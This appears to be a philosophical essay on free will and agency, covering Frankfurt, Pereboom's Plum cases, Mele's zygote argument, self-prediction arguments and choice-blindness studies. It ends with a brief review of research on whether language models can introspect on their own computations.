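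A movement that perfectly matches a person's intention may still not be their own action if the match depends on somebody else. Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions from his brain and each time decides to carry them out by stimulating the nerves to his arm. The arm moves exactly as the man intends, but Peacocke denied that the man is acting, and excluded causal chains that run through another person's intentions. The exclusion gives the right answer but doesn't explain it. An artificial nerve that passed on the same signals without deciding anything would not seem to stop the man from acting. In Joseph Knecht's example of the hardware in Yudkowsky's brain, the movements may also match the deliberation perfectly, but the deliberation belongs to whoever installed the hardware.

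Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an act if they are to be the agent's reasons for it, but he still believed that they cause it. The climber example shows that the right belief and desire can cause an act without making it intentional, but it does not show that the belief, the desire or the causal link is unnecessary for acting intentionally.

### Whether the agent does anything

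In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), David Velleman describes what he calls the standard story, in which a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement. He objects that even when this causal process works normally, the person seems to be only the place where it happens. *Agency and Alienation* quotes his description of the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

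Velleman describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him to answer more and more sharply, until they part in anger. He later realizes that old grievances had led him to resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his words so hurtful. His desires caused the resolution, and the resolution caused the words, without any attack of nerves. Yet he may well feel that his resentment, rather than he himself, ended the friendship.

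Melden had objected that if desires cause our movements, we are helpless victims of whatever happens in us. Davidson answered that a cause need not have an agent behind it. A person's own reasons are among the causes without agents, and when they cause an act, the person has acted freely and intentionally. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a second agent inside the first, because we would then have to ask what moves the second agent.

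Velleman is looking for a mental state, not a second agent, that does what we think of the agent as doing, such as intervening between competing motives and adding its weight to one of them. He proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. We can examine and reject any other motive, but in doing so we are already looking for reasons, so we can't reject this desire in the same way without ceasing to be agents. But the proposal covers two different desires. A desire to act for some reason or other may be inescapable, but it doesn't favor one motive over another. A desire to act for the best reason would do that, but people can lose it and still act, as when someone knowingly takes the worse option out of spite.

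Velleman may also expect too much of ordinary action. Ferrero, in *Action*, points out that philosophers are mainly interested in "full-blooded" agency, in which people know what they are doing and why, act after deliberating, and see their conduct as up to them. Much of what we do falls short of this. The man who quarreled with his friend did not know why he was doing it, but he still chose his insults, and he would be the one who had to apologize.

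### Desires about desires

Two decades before Velleman's paper, Harry Frankfurt tried to explain how a person can be a helpless bystander to his own desires. His essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982), begins from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand them better. He has a second-order desire, a desire to have a desire, but he does not want the craving to make him take the drug.

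Frankfurt considers second-order volitions more important. These are desires that a particular desire be the one that moves us to act. He calls a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton may reason very well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires prevails. Frankfurt counts all very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires as wantons, so the rat at its lever is one too.

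Frankfurt compares three addicts who have the same physical condition and cannot resist the drug.

- The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When he takes the drug, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him.
- The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which of them moves him.
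- The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. He would take the drug whether or not he wanted the craving to move him, so his will is not free. Nevertheless, according to Frankfurt, he takes it freely and may be morally responsible for doing so.

On this account, a motive is someone's own because that person wants to be moved by it. This also gives Velleman an answer, since the agent is present in the higher-order desires to be moved by one motive rather than another.

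Watson objects that higher-order desires are simply more desires and have no special authority. The unwilling addict wants to be free of his craving, but he might be indifferent to that desire or wish he did not have it. If that second-order desire counts as his own only when a third-order desire supports it, the third-order desire will need the support of a fourth-order one, and so on without end. If the second-order desire needs no such support, it is unclear why the craving does.

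Frankfurt saw that the series of higher-order desires could go on indefinitely, and joked that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" would stop it. But he thought we can end it without being arbitrary, because a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Suppose someone wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. If we ask whether he also wants to want this, he can properly say that the question doesn't arise, because he has already decided that nothing remains to be asked. Frankfurt later required that the person also be satisfied with the higher-order desire. In *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, Sayre-McCord and Smith explain being satisfied as having no still higher desire against it.

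These replies may stop the regress, but only by making decisiveness or satisfaction more important than the order of a desire. The absence of opposition does not seem to be enough either. A programmer could give the chess program an extra part that checks whether the score for winning determined the move and registers approval if it did. Nothing in the program would oppose this approval, but that would hardly make winning the program's own aim. The programmer could reverse the approval as easily as the score. Frankfurt could reply that the program has no desires, but then his theory would presuppose desires without explaining which systems have them.

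In "Free Agency" (1975), Watson himself suggests that whether a choice is the agent's own depends on what the agent values. He contrasts Hume, for whom reason only works out how to satisfy the desires we have, with Plato, for whom reason also determines what is worth having and can itself move us. If Plato is right, an addict's judgment that abstaining is best is more than just another desire, and he acts unfreely when his craving keeps him from what he most values. Velleman objected that people can be alienated from their values too. Someone with a harsh upbringing may still judge that all pleasure is shameful, yet feel that this judgment belongs to their parents.

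Perhaps these theories are trying to explain two kinds of ownership at once. Sayre-McCord and Smith describe an alcoholic who sincerely wants her desire for drink not to move her. The desire for drink may still be central to who she is, and she could disown it only by being dishonest with herself. They propose that a belief or desire is characteristic of someone if it is stable, especially if it would survive new experience, information and reflection, whether or not the person approves of it. The unwilling addict's craving may therefore be his own because it is so persistent, although he does not take part in it willingly.

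### Plans that last

In 1963 Davidson thought that "the intention with which" someone acts doesn't refer to any state of the person. He changed his mind when he considered people who never start what they intend to do, such as a man who intends to build a squirrel house but never picks up a hammer. Michael Bratman made intentions of this kind the center of a theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He treats them as parts of plans, which have to fit together and fit what we believe. Intentions also save us from starting every deliberation afresh, so someone who has decided to give up coffee doesn't normally reconsider it every morning.

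Bratman later used plans to explain what makes a desire someone's own. As Sayre-McCord and Smith present his view, a desire is the agent's own if she has a higher-order intention or policy of treating it as providing a reason. Suppose that a woman who gave up coffee still craves it, but has a policy of giving the craving no weight when she decides what to drink. If she gives in one morning, she acts on a desire that is not her own in this sense. Her policy settles which desires are her own because, unlike a passing second-order desire, it organizes and connects her thought and conduct over time.

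Sayre-McCord and Smith doubt that a policy has this authority by itself. They ask whether someone could have a policy of treating a desire as a reason while believing that it provides no reason. If so, she would deliberate as if something mattered when she thinks it does not, and this hardly seems to make the desire her own. If not, having the policy seems to amount to believing that the desire provides a reason, and Bratman hoped to explain ownership without such beliefs.

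Bratman's view is strongest when a person's beliefs about what is worthwhile don't settle what to choose. A young woman might think that medicine and music are equally good ways to spend her life. Once she commits to music, her wish to practice has a claim on her that it would not have had if she had committed to medicine, although she still admires both. It is less clear what he should say about small choices. Most people have no policy about their liking for tea, but nobody would conclude from this that the liking isn't theirs.

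### Answering to reasons

Philip Pettit and Michael Smith start from conversation in "Freedom in Belief and Desire" (1996). When two people discuss whether something is true, each assumes that there are better and worse grounds for believing it, and that the other can recognize them and change their mind accordingly. If a man says there is tea in the tin and a friend shows him that the tin is empty, the friend expects him to give up the belief. If he doesn't, something must have gone wrong. Pettit and Smith argue that we make the same assumptions when we discuss what to do, and that we expect desires, like beliefs, to respond to good reasons. They call being ruled by the right in this way "orthonomy", to distinguish it from autonomy, or rule by oneself.

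This account avoids the regress because a capacity to respond to reasons is not another desire that the person would have to endorse. It also explains the unwilling addict's problem, which is that his craving may stay just as strong even when he agrees with every argument against taking the drug. The willing addict has a weaker claim to be making his own choice than he does in Frankfurt's theory. If no argument could affect his craving or his delight in it, his approval doesn't give him control over either.

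Someone can repair or throw away a calculator that gives a wrong answer, but cannot persuade it to give a different one. If a chess program assigns too high a value to bishops, a programmer has to change that value. But a person who learns that coffee is keeping them awake may come to want tea instead, without anyone else having to change what they want.

The account requires that some answers to the question of what to want be better than others. But people arguing about tea and coffee soon reach a point where one of them can say only that they like the taste. Pettit and Smith could reply that a reason such as sleeplessness might still count against the coffee, and that a desire can be responsive without any argument in its favor. Requiring conversation also sets a high standard, which Hasso and the rat cannot meet. Yet a rat that has become ill after eating a certain food will want it less.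 If responsiveness is what matters, animals may have some of it, and people have it to different degrees on different subjects.

### Starting points nobody chose

All these accounts start from the person as they are when they choose, but someone may have deliberately made them that way. Watson considers the citizens in Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth to want the lives they have. These citizens may be perfectly happy with their desires and satisfy Frankfurt's conditions without being free in the way we hope to be.

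Davidson thought that at least one basic kind of freedom does not depend on where a person's desires come from. A person is free in this sense to do something if all they lack is the right beliefs and desires. Whether they could have had those beliefs and desires is, except in special circumstances, a separate question. This is a reasonable account of the freedom to have tea, but not necessarily of the freedom required for blame.

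Galen Strawson's "The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility" (1994) argues that the lack of an ultimate choice rules out true responsibility altogether. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. When people act for reasons, they do what they do because of the way they are mentally.
2. To be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for the way they are, at least in the respects that matter.
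3. To be truly responsible for the way they are, they must have chosen to be that way, and they must have based this choice on preferences and values they already had.
4. They must then be truly responsible for those preferences and values as well, which requires a still earlier choice, and so on for ever.
5. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

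The argument doesn't assume determinism, since a random event that helped form someone's character would not make the character their own work. Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that could make it fair to send some people to heaven and others to hell.

Compatibilists usually reject the premise that responsibility for an act requires responsibility for the character behind it. We praise a pianist for her playing without supposing that she chose her talent, or chose to be the sort of child who practices. Strawson can reply that such praise is very different from reward in heaven or punishment in hell, and he seems to be right that nobody could deserve those for a character they didn't choose. But his argument does not show that people never choose, since the regress depends on their being able to choose according to their preferences and values.

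### Professor Plum and Ernie

Derk Pereboom wanted to show that ordinary determinism is no better than manipulation. In *Living without Free Will* (2001), he describes a certain Professor Plum who kills Ms White for his own advantage, and he revised the cases in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014). In every case, Plum reasons before he acts, the killing fits his character, he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, and he would have acted differently if he had had certain other reasons. The later version differs only in what lies behind his reasoning:

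1. Neuroscientists can affect Plum's brain by radio. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, and they know that this will lead him to decide to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum's brain at the beginning of his life, so that he often reasons selfishly and is certain to do so now.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to resist.
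4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world, and his genes and surroundings ensured that he would often reason selfishly and would do so now.

Pereboom argues that Plum does not deserve blame when scientists press the button. He then compares that case with early programming, programming with training, and training with a normal upbringing, and sees no difference that would make Plum deserve blame. So Plum does not deserve blame in the normal case either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision. If so, nobody in a deterministic world deserves blame for anything.

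Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), needs only one unusual case. In a deterministic universe, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She works out from the laws of nature and the state of the world exactly how to put together a zygote, a fertilized egg, in a woman called Mary. It will grow into Ernie, who will decide after careful, rational thought to do the thing that brings about the event. Diana never interferes again. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

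1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for anything he does.
2. Where freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore, determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

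Ernie is a better test than the apple-picker whom Kip Werking's alien made five seconds ago, because Ernie has had thirty years to learn, make friends, regret things and change his mind. Mele himself doesn't claim the argument succeeds.

### Whether a history can make a motive one's own

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), hold that people are responsible for an act if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. Children come to see that their choices affect the world, and they accept that others may fairly resent or thank them for what they do. They base this view of themselves on evidence, such as how people have responded to them.

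Plum never took responsibility for reasoning that a button produces, so Fischer and Ravizza can excuse him in that case and still blame the Plum who had a normal upbringing. They can also excuse the apple-picker, who has not had time to take responsibility for anything. If a manipulator implanted the attitude of taking responsibility as well, they would say that the attitude is not based on the evidence in the appropriate way, though they don't fully explain what that way is. Their condition also has the odd result that a man who read Strawson and sincerely concluded that nobody is ever a fair target of blame might escape blame himself.

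Ernie took responsibility just as other people do, so Fischer and Ravizza cannot excuse him on similar grounds. Fischer accepts this and holds that Ernie is responsible, because Diana's purposes thirty years earlier do not affect how he makes up his mind.

Michael McKenna calls this kind of answer a hard-line reply, and he defends one in "A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument" (2008). He goes through Pereboom's cases in reverse, starting with the Plum who had a normal upbringing. Someone who hasn't decided whether determinism rules out responsibility should leave open whether this Plum deserves blame. If there is no relevant difference between a normal upbringing and strict training, they should also leave the question open for the Plum who was strictly trained, and likewise for the Plum who was programmed early in life and the Plum manipulated by the button. The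 undecided person therefore shouldn't start by assuming that the Plum manipulated by the button is innocent.

Pereboom answered that someone who is really undecided should be willing to learn from examples. We tend to overlook the causes of ordinary decisions, and the neuroscientists in the examples make such causes obvious. McKenna thinks the examples can also distort our judgment, because they draw attention to the scientists and away from everything Plum still has in common with a normal person.

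In a footnote to his 1971 essay, Frankfurt had already considered a case in which someone deliberately turns the willing addict into an addict. He thought that both the addict and the person who made him one might then be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compared them to two people who flick different switches at the same moment, when either switch would have turned on the light. Each is fully responsible for the light, though neither is solely responsible.

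If there is no relevant difference between manipulation and a normal upbringing, we could excuse everyone or nobody, so Pereboom's argument is only as strong as our confidence that the manipulated Plum is innocent. That confidence is high when scientists press a button during his life, perhaps because they interrupt his thinking. It is lower with Ernie, whose thinking nobody interrupts. Neither verdict seems secure enough to settle whether determinism is compatible with deserving blame.

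Plum and Ernie didn't choose their starting points any more than the calculator did, but their makers or parents set up something very different in them. If Diana had wanted only the event, she could have made a clockwork toy to bring it about. Instead she made Ernie, who considers what would follow from his options and can revise his aims when he finds a reason to. He would have decided differently if he had seen better reasons against his choice, whereas no reason would have changed what the toy did.

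## What a model of oneself adds

Ernie can revise an aim only if he can think about it, which requires some representation of himself. Such a self-model may be what a calculator lacks, but the term covers three abilities that a system can have separately: representing the options open to it, predicting what it will do, and reporting why it did something.

| System | Represents its options | Predicts its own conduct | Reports its reasons |
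|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes, one move at a time | Only its later moves | At most, it prints its scores |
| Person | Yes, including the whole set | Often, but not reliably | Yes, but sometimes wrongly |

The chess program scores a move by computing the opponent's best reply and its own best answer to that, so it relies on a forecast of its own later play. The forecast may be wrong, since the program can search further ahead once the position arises and may find a better move. The program has no forecast of the move it is selecting now until its search is over.

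### Having options and knowing about them

*Free Will – Even for Robots* (McCarthy, 2000) distinguishes having choices from being conscious of them. McCarthy defines what a system can do by its place in the world. Suppose we replaced the system's output signals with others of our choosing. The system can bring about a result if some sequence of signals would do so, whatever signals it will actually send.

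McCarthy illustrates this with three small deterministic machines. One keeps a running total, which starts at 0 and never falls. Another follows a rule that makes it send a 2 at the first step, which raises the total from 0 to 2. If it had sent a 1, the total would have become 1, so McCarthy says this machine can make the total 1 but won't. The third machine can't, because nothing it sends would stop the 2 from taking the total past 1.

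By this definition, a calculator can show a 6 after 2 + 3, since a different signal to the display would light up a 6. But nothing in the calculator represents this possibility. McCarthy ascribes no free will to a car, a lot to a human being, and a minimal kind to a chess program because it considers alternatives. The chess program represents very little about its list of moves as a whole, whereas a human player can see that a position is cramped, meaning that few moves avoid disaster, and can try to cramp the opponent. Many chess programs count the available moves when they score a position, so this difference is partly one of degree.

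Outside chess, people can also act to change their options. McCarthy's examples include someone who reasons that learning to program would give them a wider choice of occupation. He thought useful robots would need this ability too. A robot that found it had too few options could make sure it had more next time.

McCarthy takes the phrase "I can, but I won't" from Sarah McCarthy, aged four, and shows that an agent needs only two rules to draw this conclusion about itself. One is a rule for working out which situations it can reach, and the other is that it will not do anything whose result is worse than another it can reach. Greedy John could then conclude that he can take the $1 million but won't. The rules give him knowledge of his options, but he was already comparing their results without it.

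The biologist Keith Farnsworth argues in *Can A Robot Have Free Will?* (2017) that an agent with free will must generate its options from an internal model of itself, which it uses to calculate its future states under each possible response. A robot deciding whether to squeeze through a gap, for example, would have to represent its own width, whereas a chess program models only the board. Farnsworth also requires that more than one option have some chance of happening, that the agent choose by a goal it generates itself, and that it be a "Kantian whole", roughly a system whose parts produce and maintain one another. He thinks that only living organisms, perhaps including quite simple ones that can learn, meet all these conditions, and that consciousness is not necessary.

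Requiring a self-model does little to exclude robots, since engineers can give a robot a model of its own body. Farnsworth says the main obstacle is that robots are not Kantian wholes. That condition seems to concern whether a system's goals are its own, and it is not obvious why a system would have to maintain its own parts to compare options. His requirement that more than one outcome be possible would also exclude greedy John, whose mechanism is deterministic.

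### Telling people what they will choose

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, thought that there was something odd about forecasts of a person's own decisions. MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, imagines someone choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast, and an observer who knows every detail of that person's brain. His argument goes as follows:

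1. The observer works out from the present state of the brain that the person will choose porridge. If the observer keeps quiet, this forecast may be perfectly accurate.
2. If the person reads the forecast and believes it, their brain changes, because MacKay assumes that every belief has a physical counterpart there. The forecast described a brain without this belief, so it is now out of date.
3. The observer could try to allow for the effect of the forecast, but would then have to allow for the effect of that allowance, and so on without end.

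MacKay concludes that a person making a choice is never obliged to believe a forecast of it. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he admits that a scientist can sometimes allow for the effect of reading a description. For example, reading a description of your breathing might make you breathe faster, but a scientist could find a description that becomes accurate once you have read it. He thinks this is impossible for the part of the brain that takes in the description.

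However, a description of the whole brain is much more detailed than a forecast of breakfast. Let F(p) be what the person would eat after reading the forecast p. A forecast remains true after the person has read it if F(p) = p. Suppose the options are porridge and prunes. A contrary person eats whichever one was not forecast, so neither forecast can come true. A suggestible person makes either forecast come true. Someone who loves porridge will eat it whichever forecast they read. Tinker, who defends MacKay, reports a similar objection by the philosopher John Thorp, who described four cases and claimed that the agent would be right to believe the forecast in three of them.

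Tinker replies that MacKay's question is whether the agent must believe the forecast, not whether the agent could be right to believe it. *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (MacKay, 1970) defines "unconditional assent" as assent to which people are logically committed by accepting the theory and the data, whether they like it or not. For example, anyone who accepts the astronomy must accept the date of the next eclipse. But a suggestible person can reject the forecast of porridge without error, because the forecast is correct only if they believe it. This is a good answer for the suggestible person, but not for the porridge lover, whose forecast comes true whether or not they believe it. MacKay's argument therefore seems to apply only to some decisions.

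William Hasker raised a different objection, which Tinker also discusses. The observer could predict that the person will hear the forecast and believe it. Disbelieving it would then be logically possible for the person, but not really in their power. MacKay answered that Hasker was confusing what people are psychologically able to believe with what they are rationally obliged to believe. The two disagree mainly about what freedom is, since MacKay thinks a free act can have a sufficient prior cause and Hasker doesn't.

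MacKay also uses forecasts to separate voluntary from involuntary acts. Once a sneeze is far enough advanced, it will happen even if the person is told it is coming, whereas telling someone what they will have for breakfast only gives them another chance to decide. The test reflects an important feature of choices, that new information can change them. But a very simple device can be just as hard to forecast. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box that flashes red when given the prediction "green", and green when given "red". No prediction it receives can be right, although it is completely deterministic and has no desires. MacKay could say that the box doesn't believe predictions, so there is nothing it would be right or wrong to believe. In that case, his test works only for systems we already know to have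 beliefs.

The philosopher Karl Popper had made MacKay's basic logical point in 1950. As Takacs explains, Popper thought the impossibility of self-prediction suggests that the universe is indeterministic. Ismael's box is a reason to doubt this, because it defeats every prediction it receives while following deterministic rules.

### Lloyd's diagonal argument

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) tries to prove that deciding systems cannot in general predict their own decisions. He treats a decider as a Turing machine, an idealized computer with fixed rules and unlimited memory, which receives a yes-or-no problem and either answers it or runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. So no program can predict every decider, because it would then also determine which deciders never reach a decision.

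Real deciders have limited time, so Lloyd gives each of them a maximum number of steps, T, and treats silence as a No. T can grow with the length of the problem and of the decider's own description. He then uses a diagonal argument, which gets its name from the diagonal of a table:

1. Number all the time-limited deciders and all the problems. Make a table with a row for each decider and a column for each problem, and enter the answer that each decider gives to each problem.
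2. Suppose that some general method can work out any entry in the table within T steps.
3. Use this method to build a contrary decider. Given problem k, it finds out what decider k answers to problem k, and then gives the opposite answer.
4. If the method takes no more than T steps, Lloyd argues, neither does the contrary decider. It is therefore one of the deciders in the table and has a row of its own, say row n.
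5. Now give it problem n. Its answer must match the entry in its own row, but it was built to give the opposite of that entry. This is a contradiction, so the method cannot exist.

The top corner of such a table might look like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Decider 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

The diagonal entries are Yes, No and Yes, so the contrary decider answers No, Yes and No. It differs from decider 1 on problem 1, from decider 2 on problem 2, and so on down the table.

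Any general method for predicting what deciders will choose must therefore sometimes take more steps than the decider takes to choose. Lloyd applies the same argument to deciders that can simulate other deciders, including themselves, and concludes that simulating their own decision process is less efficient than going through it.

Lloyd goes further than his proof when he claims that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider. The proof concerns methods that work for every decider, but a particular decider may be easy to predict. A commenter on the post *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”* makes this point about algorithms. Lloyd gives an example from his own life. For years he studied the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, felt that anything was possible, and then ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

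*Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes that a slower, more general program can also predict all the decisions of time-limited deciders. According to Lloyd, the contrary decider's answers take at most about T² steps. If T is a million, that is about a trillion steps, which a fast computer might finish before a slow decider reached a decision.

### Lloyd's test questions

Lloyd proposes a test that a system gives itself. It has four questions:

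1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by recursive reasoning, meaning any process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I simulate, at least in part, what I and other deciders do?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

According to Lloyd, a system that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will, and one that answers yes to all four is lying. A thermostat is a decider in his sense, but it is too simple to simulate itself. Lloyd thinks a computer's or phone's operating system could pass the test. It allocates memory and processing time to programs, including itself, and has to run its procedures to find out what they will decide.

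Lloyd admits that a very simple device could cheat by answering yes, yes, yes and no to any four questions. He doesn't mind, because the test is meant to help systems examine their own sense of freedom, not to show us which of them are free. He also says that passing does not require consciousness.

The test is less useful for distinguishing choice from calculation. Many computations have results that cannot be predicted beforehand. A calculator multiplying two eight-digit numbers does not have the product until it has worked it out, and nobody would call the product a choice for that reason. Someone can also choose while knowing in advance what the choice will be. If Lloyd had noticed his habit and predicted that he would order the chile rellenos, he could still have compared them with the other dishes and preferred them.

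Lloyd better explains why options feel open during deliberation. A mechanism that compares results has to treat each option as available until it finishes the comparison, because it can't rule the others out before then. This is a limit of computation, but a system that chooses by comparing consequences will normally run into it.

### A calculator that shows whatever it shows

Even if people could predict their decisions, they would still need to make them. To see why, suppose that a calculator, instead of adding, follows the instruction to show whatever it is going to show. Given 2 + 3, it would obey by showing 5, but also by showing 4 or 900. It has to find a y for which y = y, which is true of every number, whereas an ordinary calculator has to find a y for which y = 2 + 3, which is true only of 5.

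An agent whose only rule was to do whatever it predicted it would do would be in the same position. If it predicted that it would have tea or coffee, it would have that drink. Either prediction would be correct, so accuracy would give it no reason to predict one rather than the other. Worse, anyone who convinced the agent that it was about to jump out of the window would make it jump. Its prediction would not, however, determine which drink it would enjoy more.

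Ismael reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a predicting machine that is asked what answer it is about to display. Whatever it displays will be true, so it is free to pick the answer whose effects it prefers. She suggests that decisions are self-fulfilling predictions of this kind, which extends Vladimir Nesov's remark that a decision is like a belief that determines the fact it is about. Her account also clarifies the role of desire, since a person who says "I'll have tea" cannot be wrong about having decided on tea but needs a preference to decide on it in the first place.

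### When people are wrong about their reasons

People's reports of why they acted are less reliable than they feel. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that we may have little or no direct access to our higher mental processes. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 percent the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their own behavior mostly by general theories about what makes such behavior likely, much as an outsider would.

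K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports in *Protocol Analysis* (1984), especially those given while people are still working on a problem. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical interpretations of the stocking study are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may know that the pair on the right seemed best to her and be wrong only about why it seemed so.

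Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, then at Lund University in Sweden, found a way to create a false report on purpose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they and their colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces.

1. The participant looks at two photographs and points to the more attractive face.
2. The experimenter hands over the chosen photograph and asks for the reasons behind the choice.
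3. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter uses a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most about 26% if those who later claimed to have noticed something are included. The rest explained why they had chosen a face they had just rejected. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's *Digest* that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect, which would count against the possibility that participants were just too polite to mention the swap.

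The faces in a pair were often similar, so perhaps people had little reason to care which one they got. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports a test with jam and tea in which some of the options were very different. People chose between two samples. The experimenters then secretly switched the contents before people tried their chosen sample again and explained their choice. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches. They missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, or when one tea smelled of mango and the other of Pernod.

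The participants in these experiments may still have made a choice. They pointed to a face or picked a jam before the experimenters switched anything, and their later reports could be mistaken only if there was an earlier selection to be mistaken about. The experiments also do not rule out that the participants had reasons for that first selection. The man who praised the earrings may have picked the other woman because he liked her smile.

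The stocking study is more worrying because the shoppers were wrong about the causes of the selection itself. If Davidson is right, a shopper acted for a reason only if that reason helped cause what she did. The fineness of the knit can't explain why she preferred the pair on the right to three identical pairs. She probably still wanted the best pair and believed that this was it. That belief and desire can explain her answer even if she was wrong about where the belief came from. But if people were regularly this wrong about their reasons, we couldn't rely on their explanations to find out why they chose something.

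### Reports from language models

A similar mismatch can occur without any choice. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of the company's language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to continue a text it is given. One part of the model's computation estimated the sum, and another determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

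The model had presumably learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, while developing a different method for doing them. Its explanation was false, but it had still calculated the sum. Likewise, a false account of a choice is poor evidence that no choice took place.

Other experiments suggest that language models have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the activity pattern for a particular concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most successful models, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In another experiment, which resembles choice blindness, he put an irrelevant word into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident.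 When he also inserted the word's pattern into the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. So the model seems to judge what it intended partly by checking its earlier states, which an experimenter can alter.

The evidence that language models can introspect is mixed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, 2025) compared models' answers about grammar with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. If a model could introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a very similar model's, but the study found no such advantage.

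Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) had more success with reports about decisions in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained models to choose between options such as apartments or loans using randomly chosen weights, for example how much natural light matters relative to quiet surroundings. The models had never seen the weights written down, but they could describe them with some accuracy. Further training improved their descriptions, including those of decisions the training had not covered. The models were already selecting by these weights before the training that improved their descriptions.

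## Whether mechanical causes leave room for reasons

The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings gave the wrong reasons. A broader worry is that no reason anyone gives for a movement could be right. If nerve impulses fully explain a shopper's hand movements, perhaps her wanting the best pair had nothing to do with them.

The worry that mechanical causes leave no room for reasons is much older than neuroscience. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates, in prison awaiting execution, complains about thinkers who would explain his sitting there by his bones and sinews. He says those sinews would have been in Megara or Boeotia long ago if he had not thought it right to stay. Williamson (1988), in *Mechanism and Rationality*, quotes the passage to support the view that a complete mechanical explanation of a movement rules out explaining it by a reason.

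### The man on the ladder

The best-known modern argument for this view comes from the American philosopher Norman Malcolm. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), he imagines a finished science of the nervous system that explains and predicts every movement of a human body, except those caused by an outside force, as when somebody pushes your arm up. Its laws all have the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m", and they contain no reference to desires, beliefs or intentions.

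In his example, the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and the man climbs a ladder. We would normally say that he wanted his hat back and believed he had to climb to get it. This explanation relies on a general principle, that people who want something and believe an action is necessary for it will perform the action, provided nothing counts against it. A fear of heights might count against it, or a suspicion that someone will take the ladder away. Malcolm thinks this principle is true because of what "want" means. If nothing at all stood in the man's way and he still didn't climb, he did not really want his hat. No discovery about nerves could therefore prove the principle false, but one could show that it never applies to anybody. The finished science would show this, he argues, as follows:

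1. The man's neural states are sufficient for his movements up the ladder.
2. He would therefore have moved in exactly the same way even if he had not wanted his hat.
3. One thing causes another only if the other would not have happened without it.
4. So the man's desire did not cause his movements, and no other desire causes any movement either.
5. Desires are, by their nature, states that people act on when nothing interferes. If they never affected what anybody did, nobody would have any.

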